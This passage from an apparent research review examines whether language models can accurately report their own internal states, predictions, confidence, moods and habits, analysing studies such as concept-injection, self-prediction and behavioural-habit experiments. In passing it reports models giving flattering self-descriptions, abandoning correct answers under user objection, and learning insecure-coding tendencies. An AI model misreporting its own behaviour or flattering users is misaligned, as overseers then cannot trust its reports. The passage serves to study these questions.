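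To find out what had changed, the researchers removed the newly learned weights layer by layer. The later version depended on layers five or six places earlier than the first version did. The researchers suspect that reports become accurate once the network stores preferences early enough for its existing language mechanisms to use them. In support of this, a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, reported its preferences much better when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

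They then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. One model in each pair reported accurately and the other inaccurately. For every trained component, they estimated how much it contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. The similarity averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the full effect.

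This addresses causal bypassing more directly than the injection experiments do. If a model had stored its choices and a description of them separately, the two tasks should share few components. But the ranges for accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap, so Atkinson and colleagues can't classify a single model with confidence. The accurate reporters were also all built on the later version and the inaccurate ones on the earlier, and the versions may differ in other ways that affect the similarity. The model also reports a lasting preference, learned for a character, in a new conversation where it has made no choice. A shared cause makes such a report grounded, but the model isn't observing a decision as it happens.

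### Representing the fact of having a thought

Lindsey's metacognitive criterion requires the network to represent that it is having a thought, and not only the thought's content. Zou and colleagues argue that their results support this indirectly. If a disturbance at the sixth token translated directly into the answer "six", supplying the position through the router heads should be enough to produce that answer, but the gate heads can block the answer. This rules out a direct translation, but it doesn't show that the network meets Lindsey's criterion. A burglar alarm with a master switch can also hold information about which window is open without ringing, and it has no representation of its own state beyond the sensors and the switch.

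The gates in Gemma come closer in one respect, because they respond to disturbances in many different directions. But they are known to favour the answer "no", so they may represent that the model is about to give that answer rather than that its processing is normal. Atkinson and colleagues' shared components concern preferences and don't represent the act of choosing.

In the most suggestive example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" and, in some layers, "thoughts", "imagine" and "thinking". Here a representation of thinking accompanies the content of the thought. But Claude had just read an instruction to concentrate, so these words may represent the task rather than an observation that Claude was carrying it out. Their presence also doesn't show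 that any report depends on them. One could test this by removing "thinking" from the J-space, leaving "orange" in place, and asking Claude whether it had anything on its mind while it was copying.

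## Reporting confidence, moods and habits

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave a model a thought, an instruction or a preference and then asked the model about it. Users want to know other things, such as how sure the model is of an answer or whether it would change that answer if they disagreed. Researchers didn't plant these states and habits, so they don't know in advance what a truthful report would be. They have to measure the state or behaviour separately and compare it with the report.

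### Predicting one's own next answer

Later work keeps returning to a test from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The test used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are now several generations old, so the results are out of date, but researchers still use the design.

The researchers asked a model to predict properties of its reply to a prompt without writing the reply. For a prompt beginning "Near the summits of Mount", they asked what the second character of its response would be. If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions asked whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the option that brings more wealth. The model had to answer without first reasoning in text. To check the answer, they gave the same model the prompt without the question in a separate conversation.

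Without training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues therefore finetuned a model M1 on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model M2 on the same number of examples of M1's behaviour. Both then predicted M1's behaviour on new kinds of task, with questions about the same properties as in training. If M1 relied only on the training examples, M2 should have done equally well.

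Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own behavior much more accurately than the other model did. Llama predicted itself correctly in 48.5% of cases, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly in 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly in 49.4%, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly in 36.6%. Because both models had this advantage, it can't be due to one being more capable. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

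M1 could also predict its own probabilities to some extent. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect forecast would put the probability that the second letter is "a" at 70%. Although the training examples contained only the single most likely answer, training reduced the average error of Llama's forecasts on one task from 23.0 to 8.7. Another model trained on Llama's behaviour still had an average error of 21.3 when predicting Llama.

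The researchers then changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour by finetuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, it predicted the new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and the old in 21.7%. A model that had only memorised a description of itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with earlier layers working out "Fuji" and later ones picking out the "u". Singh and colleagues accept that this would give the model privileged access but deny that it involves second-order computation, because the model only runs its ordinary process and reads a property off the result. Self-simulation would also explain why the models couldn't beat the simple guess when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the main character of a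 story or the length of a reply, since none of these fits into a single pass through the network. The models also had no advantage in predicting a habit that matters to users, which is whether they change their answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly in 74.5% of cases, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly in 76.5%.

### How alike the outsider is

M1 could predict its own behaviour better than M2 does without introspecting, because M2 is a different model. Similarly, people who guess everyone's favourite film from their own taste will be most accurate about themselves, followed by people like them, even if they never introspect. To account for this, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared models with nearly identical ones. Their 21 open models included versions of OLMo 2 that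 differ only in the random numbers used to start training.

They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not. A model's internal preference for sentence S₁ over S₂ is

Direct = ln P(S₁) − ln P(S₂)

They also asked the model which was the better English sentence and took the corresponding difference between the log probabilities of the two answers, which they called Meta. Then they correlated the Meta scores of each model A with the Direct scores of each model B. In simplified form, their analysis was

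correlation(Meta of A, Direct of B) = a + b × similarity(A, B) + c × [A = B]

where the last bracket is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. Introspection would show up as a positive c. The researchers found that similarity predicted the correlation but that being the same model added nothing reliable, either for grammar or in a second experiment on choosing the next word.

This is a strong objection to any claim of self-advantage that doesn't account for similarity between models, but it is weaker evidence that models can't introspect. The question is about English, so a model with perfect access to its own probabilities would still have reason to answer from what it has read about grammar. These models also had no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues had found very little introspection without it.

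*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a self-advantage in untrained models. In its benchmark, a model predicts a word in its next reply, forecasts its decision in an ethical dilemma, identifies which of several paraphrased questions led to a reply, and writes clues to help a fresh copy of itself guess a secret word. Models did better on tasks about themselves than other models did on the same tasks (p = 0.021). But the other models had no training on the target's behaviour, and the comparison doesn't adjust for similarity between models. In the secret-word task, for example, a copy could do well because it shares the clue writer's tastes.

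The dilemmas gave a more interesting result. The researchers measured the decisions p that GPT-5.2 reached after reasoning, its forecasts p′ of those decisions without reasoning, and its immediate answers p* when they simply posed the dilemma. They found

KL(p||p′) < KL(p||p*)

so the forecasts were closer to the considered decisions than the gut answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. Perhaps, though, a request for a forecast only makes the model consider the dilemma more broadly. Their own analysis of Qwen3-32B points that way, since attention at the last token was spread more widely when the model had to forecast. One could test this by asking for a forecast of some other careful reasoner's decision.

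The same group taught Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 questions with arbitrary words from a list of 50. Afterwards it was better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", although it had never trained on questions about itself. Self-prediction may therefore be a by-product of ordinary finetuning. However, the model could choose only among the 50 words, and a familiar prompt may have triggered the word it had learned. That would count as a correct prediction even without introspection.

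### Labels made from activations

Predicting an answer tests access to a state only indirectly. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, asked models about their activations themselves. They showed Llama-3.1-8B a series of sentences describing moral and immoral acts, each followed by a label:

label = 1 if ⟨w, h⟩ exceeds a threshold, otherwise 0

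Here h is the model's average activation over the sentence in one layer, and w is a fixed direction. The researchers chose w to be either the direction that best separates moral from immoral sentences or one of the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The model had to label a new sentence without being shown the rule.

Accuracy rose with the number of examples. It was highest for the moral direction and lower for components that account for little of the variation. It stayed below what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their internal states.

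But a model could do well on the moral direction just by judging the sentences. Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before they computed w. The activations still determined each sentence's label, but the labels no longer had anything to do with morality. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. For the principal components, they trained a linear classifier on the word embeddings, before any layer had processed them. With the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the model.

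Singh and colleagues thereby remove the evidence that the model can access its internal states, but they don't show that it can't. Even a system that can read its own activations may find it hard to learn an arbitrary direction from a limited number of examples. But as long as a classifier that sees only the input does equally well, the model's success is not evidence of such access.

They raised the same objection to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). That paper gave models text that contradicts a fact they know, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and derived three classes of label from how strongly the network represents each belief. Llama 3 70B chose the right class in 46% of cases for the known fact and 54% for the contradicting claim. A classifier that received only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome", and so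 had no sign of any conflict, reached 50% and 55%. The paper also changed the models' internal states and found that their answers shifted, which the input-only classifier's accuracy can't explain. Causal bypassing remains a problem, since the change might have reached the answers by another route.

Li and colleagues also asked models to produce a given label, and they could, but a model can do this by writing a kind or cruel sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* rules this out by making the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while it tries to raise a score that depends on its activations. In the main example, the activations became more positive over time whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded the opposite or was random. Across four models and three datasets, the effects of the feedback were small and inconsistent. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited)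 Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes choosing suitable sentences from changing how a sentence is processed, regardless of who wrote it, and reports limited control.

### Acting on confidence

A model asked how sure it is can imitate the way people talk about being sure. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) avoided asking by adapting experiments in which animals may skip a trial when they are uncertain. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or hands it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. The goal is for the team to get as many right answers as possible. A model that can use its own confidence should hand over the questions it is likely to get wrong.

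Ackerman recorded how 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025 did on science and trivia questions, then tested them on the same questions in the game. He correlated whether a model had earlier answered a question correctly with whether it chose to answer it in the game, controlling for some surface signs of difficulty such as the question's topic and length. For some models he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

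Many models showed an effect, but the correlation with correctness never exceeded 0.3. Correctness is a poor measure of confidence because models are often confidently wrong. When Ackerman used the entropy of the model's earlier answer instead, the best correlation was nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better. Some models still succeeded when they produced only the decision, so competition between the possible answers and the word for "delegate" doesn't fully explain the results.

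The surface signs often predicted whether a model would delegate a question at least as well as its confidence did, but the models often used these signs in ways that didn't match their accuracy. Several delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. Some models hardly delegated even to a teammate who had never made a mistake, which looks more like a trait from post-training than a lack of introspective access.

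Controlling for surface signs is a rather weak way to account for what an outsider could know. A model trained on the first model's record, like M2, might predict the first model's errors from patterns that topic and question length don't capture.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game requires a model to know which answer it would give, and not only whether the answer is likely to be right. The model sees a question it has answered before, learns that its answer was wrong but not what it was, and has to choose a different one. If it changes its answer with frequency c, and with frequency c₀ when the message merely says that the earlier response got lost, its score is

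(c − c₀)/(1 − c₀)

A model that always identified its earlier answer correctly would score 1. The best models changed their answers about half as much as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini succeeded on both sets of questions in a way that Ackerman couldn't explain by other strategies, such as choosing at random or adding noise. The models that did well on this test were not always those that did well at delegating, so judging confidence and anticipating an answer may be separate skills.

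### Rating a mood

In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B talk to a simulated user in 40 conversations of ten turns each, on everyday subjects like meal planning. At each turn, in a separate branch of the conversation, they asked the model to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9, and asked similar questions about its interest, focus and impulsivity. They compared the ratings with readings from a probe of the model's activations. For happiness, the probe's direction was the difference between the model's average activations when instructed to be happy and when instructed to be sad. They measured the activations on the reply before the question, so that the question couldn't affect them.

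The model's stated ratings hardly varied. On average, it used between 1.1 and 3.9 different numbers, depending on the mood. Martorell and Bianchi therefore worked with the probabilities behind the rating:

E = Σ i × P(i), with i running from 0 to 9

A model that always says 7 may still give 8 a higher probability in one conversation than in another, and the expected rating E reflects this difference. E correlated with the probe at 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for happiness, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. With random directions in place of the probe, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.17. For all but focus, the correlation was already significant at the first turn, so drift in both quantities over a conversation doesn't fully explain it. Adding the probe's direction to the activations also changed the ratings.

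It is less certain what the model is rating. The probe comes from text written in a happy or sad voice, so it may partly measure the tone of the last reply, which anyone can read. Another model's ratings of how happy the assistant sounds might follow the probe just as closely. Steering with a happiness vector doesn't settle this, because the vector, like the one for "bread", can directly make the matching answer more likely. In any case, a user who sees only the stated number gets very little of the information.

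### Habits

Unlike confidence and mood, which belong to a particular moment, a model's habits can be seen only over many conversations. People need to know these habits before relying on the model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve models and model settings behaved in nine evaluations, on topics such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. To test sycophancy, for example, they recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each academic subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with the measurements.

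When a model saw only a description of the situation, the average correlation between its predictions and its behaviour was 0.04. This rose to 0.19 when the model saw its own measured rates in other conditions, and to 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions. But when the researchers showed the model the same test questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general", its answers predicted its own behaviour just as well (0.28). The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better still (0.35). Claude Sonnet 4, given another model's measured rates, also predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did with the same information (0.28 against 0.19).

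Blandfort and Pawar also compared models' predictions about themselves with the behaviour of other models. When a model could see the test questions, its predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models. The frontier models they tested, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed no clear improvement in describing themselves, though the results are too uncertain to rule out a small one.

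The one consistent effect of putting the question in the first person was that models rated themselves more favorably than AI agents in general. On a scale from 0 to 1, they reported rates 0.15 lower for themselves when a high rate is harmful, and they reported higher rates for themselves when a high rate is to their credit, as with correct answers.

These results are consistent with those of Binder and colleagues. Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models by Binder's method, then tested how well they predicted their next answers and their habits. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on its next answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its correlation on habits only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. In Qwen3-30B, accuracy rose from 34.2% to 70.2% and the correlation from 0.13 to 0.20. They hypothesize that a question about the next answer starts the same computation that produces the answer, so training only has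 to connect the result to the report. On this account, no single pass through the network represents a rate over hundreds of situations, so the model can act on a habit without holding a description of it anywhere.

The choice of behaviour matters too. Binder and colleagues picked tasks on which models give varied answers, which leaves more for a model to know about itself. On some of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations there is hardly anything to know. They estimate the share of a model's reliable variation that other models don't have in common with it as

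1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For the subjects a model finds hard, the share is only about 0.04, because models tend to find the same subjects hard. It reaches about 0.97 on evaluations in which a model acts as an agent under a set of rules, but there the model saw only the opening situation and had to forecast a long interaction, which may be difficult for other reasons.

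### A target that moves

The obvious remedy is to train a model on a record of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on measurements of how readily each agreed with statements, then tested them on new categories of statement. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93 in Llama and from 0.76 to 0.95 in Gemma. But the training also changed how readily the models agreed, by an average of 0.27 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma, whereas the measurements used for training described the models as they were beforehand.

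For this reason, the researchers measured the behaviour again after training. They write that the tuned Llama partly describes how it behaved before training, but by their figures its predictions fit the new behaviour (0.93) better than the old behaviour it had trained on (0.74). One could repeat the procedure with fresh measurements until the behaviour stops changing, and Gemma was close to that point after one round.

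Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41, but the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12. Gemma's gain in self-knowledge is at most the difference, about 0.29. For Llama, the difference was 0.09. Training brought no consistent gain on sycophancy or on knowing which subjects are hard, so the models had apparently learned facts about particular habits rather than a general way of observing themselves.

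### Tendencies nobody described

Models can also learn to describe a habit when their training contains only examples of it. Betley and colleagues (2025), whose work Song and colleagues summarise, finetuned models to write insecure code. The training data contained no statement that the code was insecure, but when asked about themselves, the models gave descriptions such as "The code I write is insecure."

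A simpler mechanism than observation of a new trait may explain this, because a single vector added to the activations can carry such knowledge. Suppose finetuning has much the same effect as adding one vector at every token, as in concept injection. If the vector stands for something like carelessness about security, it will make the code less secure and also make the model more likely to use the word "insecure" when it describes that code. Removing the vector would then remove both the behaviour and the report, whereas removing a stored self-description would leave the behaviour in place. The model could therefore give the right answer without having examined its code or its tendencies.

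The same vector could also affect what the model says about everyone else. If the model also called the code of AI assistants in general insecure, its statement about its own code would be true but not specific to itself. Blandfort and Pawar's generic question would test this well, as would a question about a named human programmer's code.

### How much is specific to the model

Blandfort and Pawar come closest to measuring how well models know their own habits. They tested how much a model's predictions about itself add beyond what can be predicted from other models' behavior. Predictions from a bare description added nothing detectable (a partial correlation of 0.04, with an uncertainty range of −0.06 to 0.14). Predictions made with the test questions in view added a little (0.12). Squaring that figure suggests these predictions account for roughly 1 to 2% of the variation that the other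 models leave unexplained. Even this may overstate self-knowledge, since a model might just interpret the questions better than the other models do on average.

When a model predicts its next answer, the part specific to that model is much larger. Llama's lead of about 17 percentage points over GPT-4o is a third of its total accuracy, though similarity may account for some of the lead, and bringing it out took 30,000 training examples. Confidence lies in between, because models act on it, but weakly and alongside cues available to anyone. So a model's account of what it is about to do can contain information that is hard to get elsewhere, whereas "I would never lie to you" is mostly a flattering statement about AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring the behaviour directly or, where that is impossible, measuring a similar model or asking the model what AI agents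 in general would do.

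## Whether the ability can arise in pretraining

Nearly all the models that gave accurate reports about themselves in these experiments were post-trained assistants. A base model has only learned to predict text, and there is a simple argument that it could not have learned introspection that way. If the argument is right, the ability depends on post-training.

### An argument from incentives

Pretraining adjusts the weights θ to minimise the average surprise over a fixed collection of documents D:

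L(θ) = −E[ Σ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) ], with the text x drawn from D

Asvin G. and Lindsey call a base model a passive observer. It trains on documents that others wrote, and because this data doesn't depend on the model's parameters, the model's outputs never become its inputs during training. Getting better at recognising its own text or reporting its own states would therefore not lower its training loss.

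The argument is about what training rewards, but a network can have properties that training never rewarded. Rubin and colleagues found traces of injected vectors even in networks with random weights. So the argument could show at most that introspection in base models is unlikely, and its premises also need qualifying.

Language models have written some of the text in recent corpora. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted stock phrases in two corpora. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, which has 383 billion tokens and dates from before chatbot transcripts were common. In Dolma, which has 2.6 trillion tokens and includes such transcripts, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens, or about 730 times in all. This count misses chatbot text that doesn't identify its source, so the true amount must be larger.

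ChatGPT's replies in a network's pretraining data are text by another author. Learning ChatGPT's habits lowers the loss in the same way as learning Dickens's. Even if the corpus contained replies from an earlier version of the same network, the loss wouldn't depend on that connection, and the network would learn to predict them like any other text.

The second premise is true of the network's outputs but not of its internal states. Later positions read the keys and values from earlier ones, and pretraining adjusts the computation at each position partly to improve predictions at later positions. It therefore rewards a network for storing useful information in its states and reading it back. This route makes introspection possible, but pretraining rewards a network for using it only where that helps predict the text. A network can also use a state without representing it as its own, as in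 the film-review example of Singh and colleagues.

A network can predict better by tracking how accurate its earlier predictions were. Suppose each token has two possible values and the network always guesses one of them. In half of the documents its guess is correct 90% of the time, and in the other half only 50%. If the network can't distinguish the two kinds of document, it does best by giving its guess a probability of 0.7, and its average loss is 0.61 nats per token. Distinguishing them lowers the loss to 0.51, but to do that the network has to track how often its own guesses are correct.

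This may be why base models already have the mechanism that raises entropy after surprising words. Pretraining evidently can reward a network for tracking something about its own processing, but it does not reward it for reporting this.

### What human self-description can teach

People write about their own minds in diaries, forum posts and novels, and a network has to predict these texts. It can often do this by imitation. For example, it doesn't need a state that resembles a headache to learn that people with headaches complain about light and noise.

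A network's own internal state could sometimes help it predict human text. People probably write "I think" or "if I remember correctly" more often before obscure facts than before familiar ones, and a network is also less certain about obscure facts. If its uncertainty helps predict where a person would hedge, pretraining may connect that uncertainty with the words "I think". The network's hedges would then depend on its own state, even though the hedges in the training text described the writers' states.

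If a network learns from human text to connect its internal states to self-descriptions, its reports will be true only where its processes resemble a person's. For example, someone who has added two numbers on paper may write that they carried the one. Pretraining rewards the network for predicting those words even if it added the numbers by a different method, and an accurate description of that method would be a worse prediction of the text. The training loss is the same whether or not the human description is also true of the network.

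### Detecting injections at each stage

Macar and colleagues repeated their concept-injection test on the base version of Gemma 3 27B, using plain text with the labels "User" and "Assistant". The base model claimed to detect an injected thought about as often without an injection (42.3% of control trials) as with one (39.5% to 41.7% of trials at strengths of up to 4). At strength 4, the finished assistant reported an injection 38.2 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't.

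Among the published checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B, the base model and the SFT model both made many false reports. At one injection setting, the SFT model's detection rate was 11.5 points below its false positive rate. After DPO, false reports almost disappeared, and the detection rate was 9.8 points above the false positive rate. The DPO model was the first checkpoint to report injections more often in injection trials than in controls.

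The negative figure after SFT is odd because it means the injection makes "yes" less common. The scoring may be part of the reason, since the judge counts only coherent replies and injections can make replies incoherent.

These results concern two open models. The Transformer Circuits Thread paper also tested base models, but it does not establish whether the differences among post-trained Claude models come from pretraining, post-training or both.

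### The entropy gap at each stage

Asvin G. and Lindsey did a similar comparison with OLMo-3 32B, a different release. They measured each checkpoint's entropy on its own replies and on other models' replies, presenting the text as the Assistant's turn, as the user's turn or without chat formatting.

In the base model, entropy was essentially the same on the model's own text as on other models' text. After SFT, it was lower on the model's own text in the Assistant's turn but higher in the other two formats. After DPO, entropy on the model's own text was below the average for other models' text in all three formats. Reinforcement learning then widened this gap, most of all outside the Assistant's turn.

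A model can thus acquire the gap from SFT and DPO, without learning from text it writes during training. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training makes the model more confident in the Assistant's turn, so its replies there contain fewer surprising tokens. The surprise mechanism from pretraining would then lower entropy further, making the next tokens still less surprising. They offer this as one possibility and say they have no complete account.

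The base model's result is weaker evidence than it seems because each checkpoint read its own writing, and a base model's answers may be harder for any reader to predict. That could hide a small advantage on its own text. The test in which five post-trained models exchanged answers avoided this problem. In a separate test, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B read answers by five assistants, and its entropy on Llama's answers did not stand out. But the post-trained Llama had written those answers, so the test shows only that the base model doesn't distinguish its post-trained version's writing from that of the other assistants.

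SFT is enough to produce an entropy gap in the Assistant's turn but not to teach the model to detect injections, probably because only the injection test requires the model to report on its internal states. Researchers calculate entropy directly from the model's predictions, and SFT can lower it on the model's own replies just by making Assistant-like replies more probable. In the injection test, the model has to say "yes" if there was an injection and "no" if there wasn't. SFT teaches it how an answer should look, but ordinary example dialogues don't teach it to connect the answer with a disturbance in its activations, so it can still be guessing.

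### What the comparison of two replies adds

The preference data don't teach the injection task either, so it is surprising that DPO helps. To find out which part of DPO matters, Macar and colleagues started from OLMo's SFT checkpoint and trained it in different ways on the same 5,000 preference pairs. The table gives the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points.

| Further training | Difference |
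|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| Another loss that compares the two replies | +14.3 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected replies swapped at random | +0.6 |
| None | −11.5 |
| SFT on the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred replies, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | −15.6 |
| SFT on the rejected replies | −16.2 |
| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 |

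The decisive difference is between methods that compare two replies and methods that imitate one. For a preferred reply A and a rejected reply B, a DPO step changes the weights in the direction

w × [∇ ln P(A) − ∇ ln P(B)]

where w is a positive number that shrinks as the model comes to prefer A, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. SFT on A uses only the first gradient. In DPO, much of what the two replies have in common, such as their topic and language, cancels out, and training concentrates on what makes one better than the other. The reference model affects only w, so it makes sense that removing it changes little.

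The model has to learn a consistent preference for the better replies. Randomly swapping the better and worse replies keeps the comparison but removes almost the whole effect. The subject of the pairs hardly matters. Pairs from any one of eight domains, including mathematics, code and science, gave a positive difference, and leaving out any one domain still gave a difference between +8.3 and +14.2. Training on safety pairs alone had the weakest effect (+3.8 ± 2.7), so it is unlikely that the model simply learned from safety examples what an AI should say about itself.

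Singh and colleagues warn that finetuning can enable a model to solve an introspection task by installing a mechanism specific to that task. This concern applies less here because the training had a different purpose.

Preferred replies may contain fewer unfounded claims, so the model learns not to claim things without a reason. This would explain the drop in false reports. But a general reluctance to say "yes" would lower the rate of "yes" answers in trials both with and without an injection, and would not by itself make injections raise that rate. Something must also connect the trace of an injection with the answer. Macar and colleagues say they did not identify how post-training creates this connection.

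It is also unclear how much of the mechanism DPO creates. Training on 5,000 pairs about other subjects seems too little to build a detector from nothing, and DPO worked even when researchers applied it directly to OLMo's base model (+8.4). Both facts suggest that most of the mechanism's components had already formed in pretraining. One abstract of the work, by Macar and colleagues, describes introspection as "largely elicited by post-training". But in the full paper, they argue that post-training develops the gates, the features that keep the answer at "no" until an injection suppresses them. In Gemma's base model, the most important gate responds to injections much more weakly than in the post-trained model, and two others lack the characteristic response.

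The effects are also small. After standard DPO, OLMo detected and correctly named only 7% of injected concepts. In Gemma's base model, DPO gave a difference of +4.6 at best, compared with +38.2 for the official assistant. The setting that worked best for OLMo gave −4.9 in Gemma. Most of Gemma's ability at this task therefore remains unexplained.

### Whether a base model can take the test

A base model may have the ability and still fail the injection test, because it has no reason to treat the question as addressed to itself. It may instead be writing a scene about an AI. Even Gemma's assistant version reported thoughts that nobody had injected when it was given that task. The base model's rate of 42.3% may show how often it writes this kind of story. Base models also do poorly at recognising their own earlier text, and that result is ambiguous in the same way.

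This may not be the whole explanation. OLMo's SFT checkpoint also fails, even though it has learned to answer questions as an assistant. Plain-text formatting alone cannot explain the false reports either, since Gemma's assistant version made no false reports without its chat markup.

A weak sensitivity to injection should also be easier to see in a base model. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, Vogel (2025) tested a post-trained model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and found that injecting "cat" into its earlier context raised the probability of "yes" from 0.150% to 0.522%. This is an increase of about 1.25 in log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which would take a base model from 42.3% to about 72%. Even the weaker effect of Vogel's "bread" vector would take it to between 48% and 49%. The rate in Gemma's base model did not rise at all. The two models differ in many ways, but the calculation shows that a small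 effect is easier to detect in a model that already says "yes" often than in one that almost always says "no".

Vogel suggests that either sceptical text in pretraining or later training on human feedback may have taught Qwen to suppress such reports. Pretraining seems an unlikely source of Gemma's firm "no", because the base model so often outputs "yes" without an injection.

A base model might still be able to use the trace of an injection if the task were clearer. Rubin and colleagues detected this trace with a probe in the base version of OLMo 3 32B.

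### Calibration and self-correction

Base models have other abilities that resemble parts of introspection. One is calibration, which means that answers to which a model gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages it. If an outcome occurs with frequency f and the model gives it probability p, the average surprise

−f ln p − (1 − f) ln(1 − p)

is lowest when p = f. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were well calibrated when they evaluated their own answers. Several models could also learn to predict whether they knew the answer to a question, as Macar and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

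A model can be calibrated without knowing anything about itself. When it gives "Canberra" a probability of 70%, that probability is about the capital of Australia. A model that gave every answer 60% and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, yet it couldn't tell which of its answers were right. When a model judges whether its own written answer is true, another model can read the same answer and judge it too.

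More recent work has looked for uncertainty inside the network. The orderly representation of entropy that Asvin G. and Lindsey found in Llama also exists in its base model. This representation is closer to a state a model could report, but the network may make little use of it, since it hardly affected the output's entropy even in the post-trained model.

Self-correction looks even more like self-observation. Models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematical problems often write "wait" before revising a step. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, looked for this behaviour in the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a standard set of 500 problems. The model reconsidered its reasoning in about 0.6% of cases (about three problems). The researchers then gave it the beginning of a solution by a finetuned reasoning model, cut off just before that model had written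 "wait" or something similar. The base model produced such a word in 18.6% of these cases, while the reasoning model did so almost every time.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the base model's activations just before "wait" with its activations at the same tokens, such as full stops, where no reconsideration followed. The two groups were clearly separate, and they conclude that the capacity develops in pretraining.

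That may well be true of the behaviour. However, another model wrote the text that prompted most of the base model's corrections, so in those cases the base model wasn't correcting itself. Finding a mistake in a stranger's calculation doesn't require introspection, and neither does finding one in your own if the calculation is written on the page. The separate activations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a network about to write "wait" has to differ internally from one about to start an ordinary sentence, whether or not it represents anything about its own reasoning.

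Calibration and self-correction could both contribute to introspection. A model that reported its confidence would need a usable internal measure of it, and a model that detected its own mistakes would need a way to respond to them. But a model can be calibrated without reporting its confidence, and it can correct itself using only the visible text.

### Where the sentences about the self come from

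Post-training also supplies most of the words a model uses to describe itself. Šekrst traced these words through the training of two small models, Pythia-410M and OLMo 2 1B. Pythia was trained on the Pile and has had no post-training. OLMo was trained on a corpus similar to Dolma, and its developers published the versions produced by each stage. Šekrst gave the models the same forty items at 66 points during pretraining and tested OLMo again after each stage of post-training.

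Only 62 of Pythia's 42,500 continuations contained a first-person statement by an AI about itself, and on inspection all 62 looked accidental. OLMo's base model did write about machines, mostly in the third person. In 74% of the cases where it wrote an AI that spoke as "I", the prompt had started a story about a chatbot. At the end of pretraining, the model wrote about 6 continuations with a first-person AI for every 100 that described an AI in the third person. The finished assistant wrote 195 for every 100.

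The chatbot transcripts in OLMo's corpus did not teach it the usual disclaimers during pretraining, as Šekrst had expected they would. After the words "As an AI language model, I don't have", the base model gave "access" a probability of 0.96 and "feelings" 0.0013, much as one would expect from how often people write "I don't have access". After SFT, each word had a probability of about a quarter. The SFT dialogues total only 0.65 billion tokens, against four trillion in pretraining, but they contain "as an AI language model" 2,664 times per billion tokens.

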